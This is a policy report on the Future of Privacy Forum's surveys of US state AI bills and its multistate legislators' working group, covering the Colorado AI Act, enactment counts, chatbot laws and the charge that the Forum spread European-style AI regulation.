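# The Future of Privacy Forum's State AI Reports and Its Working Group of State Legislators

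## The Forum, the legislators' working group and the bills at issue

The Future of Privacy Forum ("the Forum") is a non-profit organization in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy and AI policy. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, described it in a February 2025 statement on its website as an independent think tank working with companies and policymakers. Companies supply most of its money. Its staff write briefs on individual laws and surveys of a year's bills, such as *The State of State AI*, which covers the 2025 legislative sessions. From 2023 until February 2025 they also convened the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group ("the working group"), a group of state lawmakers interested in AI. Free-market critics came to see the group as a way to bring in European-style regulation, while consumer and civil-liberties groups saw industry influence in the related bills.

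### The kind of bill in dispute

Legislators across the United States were debating more than 400 AI bills in the spring of 2024, as Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) of the Associated Press reported in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes*. Most dealt with one industry or one use, such as deepfakes in elections. The bills at issue here are broader and concern AI that helps decide who gets a job interview, an apartment or medical care. Colorado was the first state to pass one. The Senate gave final approval by 28 votes to 7 and the House by 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17, 2024.

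The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), is usually called the Colorado AI Act. Almost all of it depends on the term "consequential decision", which means a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, at what cost or on what terms a person gets education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A "high-risk AI system" is one that makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it. A factor is substantial if it assists in the decision and could change the outcome, which is a fairly low bar. Software that ranks job applicants would count even if a manager makes the final choice, provided the manager relies on the ranking. Spreadsheets, spell-checkers and antivirus programs fall outside the act unless they make a consequential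 decision or are a substantial factor in one.

A company's duties depend on its role. A developer builds a system, or deliberately modifies one in a way that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A deployer uses a high-risk system. If an employer buys the ranking software from a vendor, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), written by three members of the Forum's staff, compares this split to the one in privacy law between the company that controls personal data and the company that only processes it.

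Both owe consumers "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their race, age, sex, disability or another protected trait. Rice and colleagues read the word "impact" as extending the definition beyond intentional bias to neutral-looking practices that fall harder on one group. The duty of care is weaker than the outright ban on algorithmic discrimination proposed in a California bill of the same year, AB 2930. In Colorado, a discriminatory result alone would probably not put a company in breach. Breach would depend on whether the company had taken sensible precautions, given the circumstances and the standards of its industry.

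The rest of the act specifies those precautions. A developer must give deployers a summary of the training data, the system's known limits, an account of how it tested for bias, and instructions for monitoring. It must also publish a statement on its high-risk systems and how it manages their risks. If it learns that a system has caused or probably caused discrimination, it has 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knows of.

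Deployers carry more of the load. They must:

- run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment, at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- tell people before a high-risk system plays its part in a consequential decision about them;
- after an unfavorable decision, give the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible;
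- publish a statement on the high-risk systems they use, and report discrimination they discover to the attorney general within 90 days.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees can skip the risk program, the assessment and the public statement if they meet further conditions, including not training the system on their own data. A separate rule requires that consumers be told when they are interacting with any AI system, high-risk or not, unless it is obvious.

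An impact assessment is a document in which the deployer, or a contractor it hires, records the system's purpose, its input and output data, the foreseeable risks of discrimination and the steps against them, the performance measures, and the monitoring after launch. In an audit, somebody tests the system, ideally an outsider. The Colorado AI Act requires no outside audit, and Rice and colleagues pointed out that it leaves deployers free to choose how they measure bias. Companies don't routinely file their assessments, but the attorney general can demand them. Assessments handed over this way are still exempt from the state's open-records law.

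Only the attorney general can enforce the act. It gives individuals no right to sue, but it doesn't affect their claims under other laws. If the attorney general sues the employer with the ranking software, and the employer has kept up its program, assessments and notices, the court presumes that it used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. An employer that violated the act can also defend itself by proving that it found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise follows a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The act therefore rewards companies for documented effort, and its critics disagree about whether that effort is a burden or a formality.

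The act also counts banks and insurers as compliant if they are already subject to comparable rules, and it does not require any company to reveal trade secrets. Its duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but legislators postponed them to June 2026, as Rice (2026) recounted in *SB 189*. They then replaced the act with SB 189, a narrower bill that drops the risk-management policy and the impact assessment, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

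### From privacy bills to a national group

The working group began with privacy. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, led the Connecticut working groups in which industry groups and merchants negotiated the state's 2022 privacy law, according to the governor's office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Enacting a Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law* (2022). The multistate effort began less formally, when Maroney, while working on his bill, started talking with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator in Colorado who was working on a privacy act there. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, or IAPP (2023), reported from its own conference that Maroney concluded lawmakers should share tactics as well as expertise: how bills were getting passed, and how companies could comply with them.

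By 2023 the talks had grown and turned to AI. Byte Back (2024), a law blog, reported that the AI group started that summer, with Maroney leading and the Forum facilitating, and that it had met seven times and included lawmakers from nearly thirty states. Maroney said about 100 lawmakers and staff met every two weeks. (Members later wrote that they had worked together "since 2022", which presumably counts the privacy talks.) Many members had no background in technology, so the group heard from AI experts and reviewed laws other states had already tried. Maroney openly wanted the group to do more than educate its members. He told the IAPP's audience of privacy professionals that "aligning definitions" would make it easier for them to comply.

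Bills followed quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) described Maroney's SB 2, a broad AI bill, as created with the help of the interstate group. Maroney and Rodriguez coordinated their drafting after the group's meetings, and the Colorado bill largely tracked the Connecticut one. The two senators did the drafting themselves, but they had met their allies and many of the first critics of their ideas at those meetings. It is therefore hard to separate the group's role as a seminar for legislators from its role as a place where legislation started.

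On April 18, 2024, lawmakers from Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Texas and Virginia jointly argued in public for their proposals. They presented the bills as a first step and warned against conflicting state rules. According to Bedayn and colleagues, Shelley Hughes, a Republican senator from Alaska, said that legislation is "not in stone" and that legislators can adjust it later. Within three weeks, Colorado's bill had passed and Connecticut's had died after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto.

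Companies had noticed the coordination by September 2024, when Chandler Morse, who runs public policy at the software company Workday, told Axios that the company had "deemed some state lawmakers a 'shadow Congress' on AI". Ahead of the 2025 legislative sessions, the Forum announced on October 21 that the working group had expanded to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, and it gave the group a public web page.

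### Who ran it, and how

Any state legislator or state public official could join the working group, as could their current staff. The Future of Privacy Forum's page for the group, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, describes open sessions, with outside experts invited to present and join a discussion, alternating with closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Besides AI bills, the sessions covered data privacy, enforcement, workforce training and non-consensual intimate images. All sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which the Forum took to mean that participants would not pass on details of the conversation, even to "other FPF staff". That phrase implies that some Forum staff were present, but it doesn't show whether they attended the closed sessions.

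A steering committee of eleven, chaired by Maroney, chose the topics, agenda and speakers. The other Democrats on it were Rodriguez of Colorado, Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Representatives Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota, Senator Kristen Gonzalez of New York and Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. The Republicans were Hughes of Alaska, Representative Fiona McFarland of Florida and Representative Giovanni Capriglione of Texas. The eleventh member was Maureen Mahoney, an official at the California Privacy Protection Agency. At least three members (Maroney, Rodriguez and Capriglione) sponsored broad AI bills of their own. Polonetsky said the Forum had no role in Capriglione's bill.

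The Forum called itself a neutral facilitator, and Maroney later said it was "purely providing administrative support", as Privacy Daily reported in *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025). Both had reasons by then to play down the Forum's role, but the written procedure mostly supports their description. Lawmakers had the final say on the program, and the Forum's corporate members had access to the group only when the committee invited one of them as an expert.

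"Purely administrative" understates the role of the Forum's staff, who helped to find speakers. An expert who wanted to address the group had to write to Tatiana Rice, then the Forum's deputy director for US legislation. The staff would review the material and pass it to the committee "as appropriate". Whoever assembles the list of candidates has some influence over what busy part-time legislators hear, even if someone else picks from the list. Because the sessions were confidential, it is difficult for outsiders to tell how much influence the staff had.

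### The open letter and the promised drafts

On December 12, 2024, the working group published an open letter, the IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024). Sixty-two lawmakers from 32 states signed it, well under a third of the membership the Forum had announced. All but two of the eleven steering committee members, McFarland and Mahoney, signed.

The signatories expected Congress to do nothing. They agreed that state AI policy should rest on strong consumer privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives, and that humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or run critical infrastructure. These beliefs don't commit the signatories to a law like the Colorado AI Act, although the letter lists that act among the achievements of 2024.

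In their letter, the lawmakers said they were "working together on legislation for 2025" and intended to release draft model bills (template texts that legislators elsewhere can adapt) by the beginning of January, then collect comments in online sessions. They added that a model bill by particular members would not imply endorsement by any other member or by the steering committee. The Forum had already drawn the same distinction on its page, for itself as well as the group, stating that the group did not aim to advance specific proposals but that individual members might file bills or release models on their own initiative. These statements are consistent, but a letter under the group's name that announces drafts and directs readers to the group for ways to comment on them looks much like the work of a group with a legislative program, and it's not surprising that opponents read it that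 way.

It is unclear whether the group released the drafts as planned. The Forum's page for the group, last updated on February 25, 2025, contains no model text and no schedule for the comment sessions. Members filed bills for the 2025 legislative sessions, including Maroney's new SB 2, but their individual bills are not evidence that the group released a common template.

### After the Forum left

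The Forum withdrew on February 25, 2025, amid the accusations about European-style regulation. In April, Maroney told Privacy Daily that the working group was "on pause", and there is no public sign that it has resumed under another host.

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy is the nearest thing to a successor, though it did not call itself the working group's new convenor. It launched a State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff, with a first session on September 26, 2025. Kshirsagar (2025) announced it in *The State AI Policy Forum*, promising arrangements similar to the old working group's, with a neutral venue, the Chatham House Rule and a steering committee of state legislators. However, sessions are by invitation, and the center planned an advisory council of academics. Kshirsagar presented the venture as new and did not mention the old working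 group. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* likewise called it a "new multi-state legislative group" meant to give legislators a fresh start.

Its public record so far is thin. The first session took place, but the center has announced no model bill or joint position, and Kshirsagar had said that the aim was knowledge "rather than outcomes". In Mercer Times' *Princeton SPIA outlines efforts to inform AI policy and educate future leaders*, the center's executive director, Tithi Chattopadhyay, expressed hope that it would become a resource for state and local legislators.

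Legislators have continued to coordinate on bill language elsewhere, without a think tank or a university. In 2025 Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, founded "Frontier AI Legislators", a private chat on the messaging app Signal. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reported nine members from seven states, including Monique Priestley of Vermont and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of California. Bores, Priestley and Bauer-Kahan had all signed the open letter. As of March 2026 the chat had no Republican members. Members share and adjust bill text and compare what lobbyists tell each of them. While Bores was working on New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, members worried that a weakened section on third-party audits would become the upper limit for other states. This was part of the reason Bores and a co-sponsor saved audits for a separate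 bill.

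## What the Forum's reports of 2024 and 2025 found

The Forum published two long surveys of state AI bills, one in September 2024, while it was still running the working group, and one in October 2025, eight months after it had left the group. The 2024 survey is close to a manual on the type of bill Colorado had just passed. The 2025 survey counts every AI bill that might affect companies, and by then legislators had largely moved on from the Colorado model.

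For *U.S. State AI Legislation*, Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024) compared key bills from 2023 and 2024 and drew on their dealings with legislators, including those in the working group. Six outsiders reviewed the draft: Senator Maroney, two people from Workday, and one each from the software trade group BSA, Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. A supplement offers sample wording for business duties and individual rights.

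Rice and colleagues called regulating consequential decisions the most common approach in the states, but they gave no total for comparison. They counted at least seven proposals in 2024 that used the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and at least ten that used "automated decision tool" or a similar term. Most of that year's AI bills dealt with a single industry or use, so the claim holds only for bills that set general rules for private companies.

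### Which systems a bill covers

Such a bill has to settle what counts as AI, which areas of life it covers, how much the AI must contribute to a decision, which companies have duties, and what is exempt.

Legislators largely agree on how to define AI. Most borrow the definition of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition covers a lot of ordinary software, so the rest of the bill has to narrow its scope.

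The bills mostly cover areas of life that civil-rights law already protects, such as work, housing and lending. California's AB 2930 had a longer list that included utilities, parole, adoption and voting. Almost every bill also requires a "legal or similarly significant" effect on the person, wording inspired by the European Union's privacy regulation. Legislators had not agreed on how to treat advertising, such as whether a company that shows a job advertisement to some people and not to others has made a decision about their access to work.

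Bills divide the duties between developers and deployers because each lacks information that the other has. An employer that buys hiring software doesn't know how the vendor trained it, and the vendor usually can't see how the software affects the employer's applicants. This division works poorly for open-source models, because the developer may not know who is using them.

Rice and colleagues found that the most difficult part was defining how much the AI must contribute to the decision. Legislators were working with three thresholds. The lowest covers AI that is "facilitating" a human decision. The middle one, Colorado's "substantial factor", covers AI whose output assists in the decision and could change it. The highest is "controlling factor", which was used in a California bill that did not define it.

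Suppose an employer receives 500 résumés for one job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 and picks ten people to interview.

Under the term "facilitating", the bill covers the software because the ranking helps the recruiter choose. It would probably cover the software even if the recruiter read all 500 résumés and used the ranking only to decide which to read first.

The bill also covers it under "substantial factor". The applicant in 51st place lost the chance of an interview because of the ranking, so the output could change the outcome. If the recruiter had read every application and formed an independent view, the employer could argue that the ranking did not assist in the decision. The state could answer that a ranking on the recruiter's screen is still capable of swaying the choice.

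Under "controlling factor", the employer would say that the bill doesn't apply because the recruiter was in control. That is reasonable for the ten people invited to interview, but nobody read the other 450 résumés, so the ranking determined the outcome for those applicants. Because the bill doesn't define the term, a court would have to choose between the two readings.

Industry representatives objected to the low threshold because it could cover calculators, Excel spreadsheets and scheduling tools. Civil-rights groups objected to the high one because a company could escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the software's choices. Neither side supported "substantial factor". Companies found it unclear, and civil-society groups thought it protected too few people.

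A little evidence supported the civil-society side. New York City's law on hiring software applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Rice and colleagues cited researchers who checked 391 employers there and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These low counts don't prove evasion, because an employer with no report may have broken the law, decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or not used such a tool.

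### Prohibition or duty of care

Rice and colleagues compared California's prohibition on discrimination with Colorado's duty of care. They thought a blanket prohibition was more likely to make a company liable for a discriminatory result, no matter how careful it had been.

The California model, AB 2930, changed while the Future of Privacy Forum was writing its survey. In July 2024 *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a preview of the survey, described the bill as barring deployers from using a tool that "results in algorithmic discrimination". By September the bill barred use only if an impact assessment "identifies a reasonable risk" of such discrimination.

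The difference matters if, for example, the résumé software marks down older applicants for no good reason. Under the July version, the employer has broken the law. Under the September version, it must stop using the software if its assessment finds the risk, but if a careless assessment finds nothing, it's unclear whether the ban applies. In Colorado, completed assessments and notices would give the employer a presumption of reasonable care. So the two models had become much more similar than the labels "prohibition" and "duty of care" suggest, and both relied heavily on what companies found in their own assessments.

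Industry representatives favored the duty of care, while consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil-rights standards. Existing civil-rights law calls for further analysis before an unequal effect counts as discrimination, so it does not impose simple strict liability either. Rice and colleagues left open how the new provisions would fit with that analysis, probably the question a company's lawyers would most want answered.

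### Duties, rights and exceptions

The business duties in these bills resemble Colorado's. Rice and colleagues were cautious about also requiring audits, because there were no standard methods for them. Critics of New York City's audit rule said its statistics could differ from the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in employment law, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's.

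Individual rights in the bills also start out much like Colorado's, with notice, explanation and correction. Bills then tend to offer either an opt-out, which lets a job applicant ask for a different selection process before the software ranks anyone, or an appeal, which lets a rejected applicant ask for a human to review the decision. An opt-out is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know what the software does, and by the time of an appeal the employer may have filled the job. Some bills excuse the company when a request is not feasible, or when delay might endanger the person's life or safety.

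Most bills left enforcement to the state attorney general. Consumer and civil-rights groups wanted individuals to be able to sue, while companies feared a surge in lawsuits. Rice and colleagues mentioned compromises, such as requiring proof of injury or letting the right to sue expire after a set period.

Four kinds of exception were common. Bills exempted everyday technology such as spell-checkers, companies that other laws already covered, small businesses that used off-the-shelf systems as intended, and activities in the public interest such as research and product recalls. Some legislators opposed the small-business exception on the ground that civil-rights laws contain none. (That is not quite right. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, applies only to employers with at least 15 employees.)

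The survey had only a couple of pages on generative AI and frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems. A year later, both were much more prominent.

### How the 2025 survey counted

For *The State of State AI*, the Future of Privacy Forum tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect private companies. It left out bills that mention AI only in passing, bills that change criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment and public education. It included bills on government use of AI if they were likely to impose requirements on vendors.

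Other trackers count far more because they keep most of this. The National Conference of State Legislatures listed 1,033 AI bills for 2025, among them many on schools, crime and elections. But the exclusion of bills with no duties for companies doesn't explain the whole gap. The Future of Privacy Forum's supplement sorts the longer list and finds 295 bills that impose duties on industry, against about 160 of the Forum's own 210. (The sorted bills add up to 980, and the supplement doesn't explain the missing 53.)

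The subject exclusions probably account for much of the remaining difference, though the exclusion of housing is questionable. The Forum left out housing bills because it considered them less likely to put direct obligations on companies that develop or use AI. But the IAPP (2025) described a Maine bill to ban landlords from setting rents with AI, which would restrict a business directly. The IAPP's own tracker is even narrower, as it follows only bills that cut across industries.

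None of these totals is the correct one. The Forum's is reasonable for a company that wants to know which bills might create work for it, but it is a poor measure of how much AI legislation the states produce. The Forum counted twenty AI laws enacted in 2025, while Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, put the number at 159, using the broader count of New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

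### What became of the twenty "enacted" laws

Even the figure of twenty enacted bills was too high, because it included bills still waiting for a governor's signature. An endnote defines "enacted" as having passed both chambers. Governors had signed eleven of the twenty, but not the other nine, eight from California and one from New York. The Forum disclosed this, and its web summary uses the more careful phrase "enrolled or enacted", but the survey itself repeatedly labels the pending bills "(enacted)".

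Three of the nine bills never became law. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept certain companion chatbots away from children, as Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) records. He also vetoed SB 7, on automated decisions by employers, and SB 11, on warnings for software that imitates real people. He signed the other five California bills: SB 53 on frontier models, SB 243 on companion chatbots, AB 316 on legal defenses, AB 489 on AI that poses as a licensed health professional, and AB 853 on labeling AI content. New York's RAISE Act, also on frontier models, became law in December 2025.

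That leaves seventeen. Employment had been one of the most popular subjects for new bills, but SB 7 was the only one of the twenty devoted to it, so after its veto the list had no law specifically on AI at work.

The Forum reported that "around 9%" of the bills it covered were enacted, but gave rates of 15%, 24% and 26% for the three main categories of bills that regulate industry. An overall rate can't normally be lower than the rate in every category, so these figures need further explanation.

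The rates differ largely because of which laws and bills the Forum counted. The 9% is twenty laws out of all 210 bills. About 50 of those bills put no duties on industry, mostly because they concern government use and strategy, and the Forum had excluded laws solely about government use from the twenty. Dividing the twenty by the 160 bills with industry duties gives 12.5%, or about 11% after the vetoes. The category rates are higher still because one law can count in several categories. Utah's HB 452, on mental-health chatbots, appears in all three.

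| Category | Bills with industry duties | Forum's enactment rate | Laws the Forum listed | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use or context (health care, employment, high-risk decisions) | 67 (42%) | 15% | 9 | 8 (12%) |
| Technology (chatbots, generative AI, frontier models) | 47 (29%) | 24% | 10 | 8 (17%) |
| Liability and accountability | 38 (24%) | 26% | 8 | 8 (21%) |

The number of bills in each row is calculated from the Forum's percentages, and another eight bills, mostly comprehensive ones, fall outside the three categories. The published rates imply about 31 laws, but the Forum's lists have only 27 entries, and the supplement doesn't account for the other four. The correction doesn't change the order of the categories. Bills about a particular use of AI were the most common and the least likely to pass.

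The 9% is also misleading as a rate for all the bills the Forum tracked. The survey's introduction states that most of the enacted bills concerned government use or state investment. That can't be true of the twenty laws, which were chosen to exclude measures solely about government. The supplement's breakdown by party includes the government laws and attributes 40.5% of enacted bills to Republicans and 59.5% to Democrats. The smallest whole numbers that produce this split are 15 and 22, which would mean at least 37 enacted bills, or roughly 18% of the 210.

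The Forum had changed its rules for which laws to count during the year. In July, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2025 Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2025) still included laws on government use. Its headline gave 22 enacted laws, but the list below it had 16, plus two awaiting signature. Anyone quoting the Forum's numbers should check which bills they include, though none of this suggests an attempt to mislead.

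### Chatbots and the turn to disclosure

Chatbots were the clearest new subject of 2025. Seven chatbot bills passed at least one chamber, and the Future of Privacy Forum counted five as enacted. The veto of AB 1064 reduced that to four. No state had enacted a chatbot bill in 2024. Legislators were reacting to lawsuits and news reports about chatbots that had allegedly encouraged young people to harm themselves.

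Six of the seven bills require the operator to tell users that they're not talking to a human. New York's law also requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to crisis services. California's SB 243 adds reminders every three hours for minors. Utah restricts advertising and the sale of users' health information, and gives companies a legal defense if they maintain certain safeguards.

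These laws cover different products. Maine's applies to any software that simulates human conversation, and requires notice where a reasonable consumer might be misled. New York's applies only if the system remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. An airline's customer-service bot could therefore need a notice in Maine but not be covered by New York's law.

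The Forum presented the chatbot laws as part of a wider move from broad frameworks to narrow rules based on disclosure. High-risk and automated-decision bills made up about 11% of the 210, but no state enacted a new standalone law of this kind. Virginia's legislature passed one, HB 2094, but the governor vetoed it. Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 only after narrowing it mainly to transparency, and the bill still failed.

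The number of laws is weak evidence of a shift, since it fell only from one (Colorado's) to zero. The changes to the bills are better evidence, because sponsors removed or narrowed governance duties to get them passed. Some of those duties also survived in privacy law. Connecticut added impact assessments for automated decisions to its privacy law through SB 1295, and regulators in California and New Jersey were writing similar rules under theirs.

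The disclosure trend was real but smaller than the Forum's figure. The Forum counted eight "enacted laws and regulations" that require companies to tell people about AI, but one was SB 7, which Newsom vetoed, and two were sets of privacy regulations that the supplement listed as unfinished. The Forum was also unsure that disclosure would do much good. It compared the trend to the "notice and choice" approach in privacy law, which advocates have long criticized for leaving consumers to protect themselves.

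### How the expectations for 2026 fared

The Forum expected three issues to grow in 2026: disputed definitions, agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) and algorithmic pricing. It also expected health care, chatbots and frontier models to come up again.

The prediction about definitions was correct, though it was a fairly safe one. By March the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, and the bills still defined "chatbot" in different ways.

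The pricing forecast was more specific and held up well. New York had required disclosure of personalized algorithmic pricing in 2025, and the Forum thought stronger disclosure rules or prohibitions might follow. *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026* (Rice and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described bills in Maryland and Connecticut that ban retailers and delivery services from using a consumer's personal data to set a customized price, with exemptions for things like loyalty programs. Babwah Brennen listed Connecticut and Republican-controlled Nebraska among the states that had enacted pricing laws by July.

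Agentic AI has not yet become a major subject of state law. It is missing from Babwah Brennen's review of the 2026 sessions and from Rice and Zweifel-Keegan's list of major new laws. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) named automated decisions, companion chatbots, deepfakes and AI-enabled professional services as the areas where states were passing rules. The Forum had noted that few bills dealt with agents directly, so it was forecasting debate more than a large number of new laws.

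The number of chatbot laws grew much more than the survey's outlook suggested. By July 1, 2026, states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Babwah Brennen also described a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, with Colorado's retreat as the main example. This fits the trend the Forum reported in 2025.

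The other half of that trend, the shift from governance duties to disclosure, looks less settled. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan observed that chatbot bills were becoming a way to regulate AI more broadly. By August, according to Steptoe, California's Assembly and Senate had each passed a companion-chatbot bill with annual risk assessments and independent audits for child safety. Illinois legislators had passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of frontier models. The Colorado AI Act covered far more products but had not gone that far on audits.

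No 2026 edition of *The State of State AI* seems to have appeared by early December. The Future of Privacy Forum's public *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) follows chatbot bills that have passed at least one chamber. The Forum provides its tracking of other AI policy to its members.

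## The charge that the Forum spread European-style regulation

In October 2024 the policy analyst Dean Ball accused the Forum of leading a campaign to regulate AI state by state. He made the charge in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, while attacking a draft bill by Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas Republican on the working group's steering committee. Over the next six months others repeated the charge, including Senator Ted Cruz, the investor Joe Lonsdale, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

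Capriglione's draft, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, resembled the Colorado AI Act but went further. It put duties on companies that only distribute AI systems, required impact assessments twice a year and created a state AI council that could write binding rules. It also prohibited some uses of AI, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does. One prohibition covered any system "capable of" inferring a person's emotions without consent. Ball pointed out that every language model can recognize emotion in text, so the draft might have outlawed ordinary chatbots by accident.

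He attributed the core of the draft to "a well-funded, sophisticated organization", clearly meaning the Forum, but produced no document to support the claim. His evidence was that four members of the steering committee had introduced very similar bills within about a year: Capriglione, Maroney in Connecticut, Rodriguez in Colorado and Maldonado in Virginia.

### Ten states at once

Ball's second essay, in February 2025, is more careful and makes a better case. He wrote it the week Vice President JD Vance criticized European AI rules at a summit in Paris, and argued that American states were about to adopt similar rules anyway. In Hyperdimensional he listed ten states with bills, filed or expected, that were "substantially similar" to Colorado's: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. The bills worked similarly and often shared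 whole phrases. Forum staff had published broadly supportive articles about them, and legislators in the working group had publicly thanked the staff for their help.

Ball thought this couldn't have happened by chance. He no longer claimed that the Forum had drafted anything, and he conceded that it was "impossible to say" who had led the effort. But he found it hard to believe that the Forum had been an entirely neutral facilitator.

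Ball also said that after Europe passed its privacy regulation, American states wrote privacy laws of their own, and a profession of compliance specialists grew up around them. When concern about algorithmic discrimination spread, he said, many of the same academics, activists, lobbyists and legislators expected to repeat the pattern, with a European law first and narrower state laws after it. He believes the Forum, which has an office in Brussels, helped bring the European rules to the United States. But if so many people already shared the plan, similar bills might well have appeared without the Forum.

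Ball's claim that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill is too strong. Of the ten states on his list, only Connecticut, Maryland, Texas and Virginia had a legislator on the committee. Adding Colorado brings the total to five of the committee's ten legislators, though Ball may have missed some bills.

The other six states had no legislator on the committee. Sponsors there may have been ordinary members of the working group, whose names the Forum did not publish. They may also have copied the Colorado AI Act, which was public by then. Ball was right that legislators had coordinated, as the members themselves said, but the list is much weaker evidence of what the Forum contributed.

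Privacy World (2025), a law blog, described Virginia's HB 2094 as drawing on both the Colorado AI Act and a model bill from the working group. If so, the group did more than exchange ideas. However, the group may never have released such a bill, and one written by some of its members would not necessarily be the Forum's work.

### European wording in the Virginia bill

Ball's best textual evidence comes from the exemptions that both the EU AI Act and HB 2094 make to their "high-risk" categories. He printed the two passages one after the other.

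| Exempt if the system is meant to | EU AI Act | Virginia HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|
| Handle routine steps | "perform a narrow procedural task" | Same words |
| Polish finished work | "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | Same words |
| Find patterns in decisions | Detect patterns or deviations, if not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review | Detect patterns or deviations, with no condition about human review |
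| Prepare for an assessment | Do a preparatory task for an assessment in one of the act's listed high-risk uses | Do a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision |

The four exemptions appear in the same order and in nearly the same words as in the European text, so somebody must have copied that text or another bill that had copied it. The European text was public, so the match doesn't show who did the copying.

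The passage is also an odd choice as proof of heavy regulation, because it reduces the number of systems the bill covers. For example, the European exemption covers software that flags managers whose hiring decisions depart from their past pattern only if the software isn't meant to override or influence those decisions without proper human review. Virginia's version exempts more software because it has no such condition, so a company lobbyist would have had as much reason to borrow it as a supporter of European-style regulation.

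Ball also compared the impact assessments. The European version covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, who might be affected, what harm might follow, and how people will oversee it. Virginia's covers the system's purpose and benefits, the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and monitoring after launch. They share the same idea in mostly different wording, and almost any impact assessment would cover purpose and risk.

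The Virginia bill was stricter than the EU act in one respect. Article 27 of the EU act, as adopted in 2024, requires this assessment mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer using hiring software would have needed an assessment in Virginia but not under Article 27. Ball himself noted that most of the state bills would make developers liable for negligence, even though the EU had just backed away from its own AI liability proposal.

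In most other respects the European law is much broader and more demanding. A company must put a high-risk system through a formal conformity assessment before selling it in the EU, and the act also covers medical devices, policing, border control and general-purpose models. The Colorado AI Act has no approval stage and mainly addresses discrimination. Ball called it "a fact" that the state bills imported major parts of the AI Act. That is fair for the risk categories, the paperwork developers give deployers, and some of the wording, but the bills did not import the European approval system.

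Ball used an estimate of the AI Act's cost as a rough guide to the cost of the state bills. The Center for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, had estimated that the Act would add up to 17% to a company's spending on AI, and more typically 5% to 15%. That figure may be too high for the state bills, because companies would not have had to pay for conformity assessments under them. It may also be too low, as Ball pointed out, because the estimate predates ChatGPT and assumes systems with one narrow purpose.

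There is no sign that consumer and civil-liberties groups publicly argued that the likeness to the EU law was superficial, though they could have. They criticized the bills for being too weak instead. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called Virginia's bill "full of loopholes" and New Mexico's HB 60 "strong and promising". Ball lists both as versions of the same law, but at least one group that followed the bills closely thought the differences between them were large.

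### The Forum's money

On January 24, 2025, Thierer asked Jules Polonetsky, the Forum's chief executive, on social media about the Forum's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky replied that it was a "neutral facilitator", according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*. In a February 2025 op-ed for Fox News, Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, called the Forum "government-funded" and accused it of drafting state bills to keep President Biden's AI agenda alive. He wrote that public records showed federal agencies had obligated nearly $5 million to it in fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

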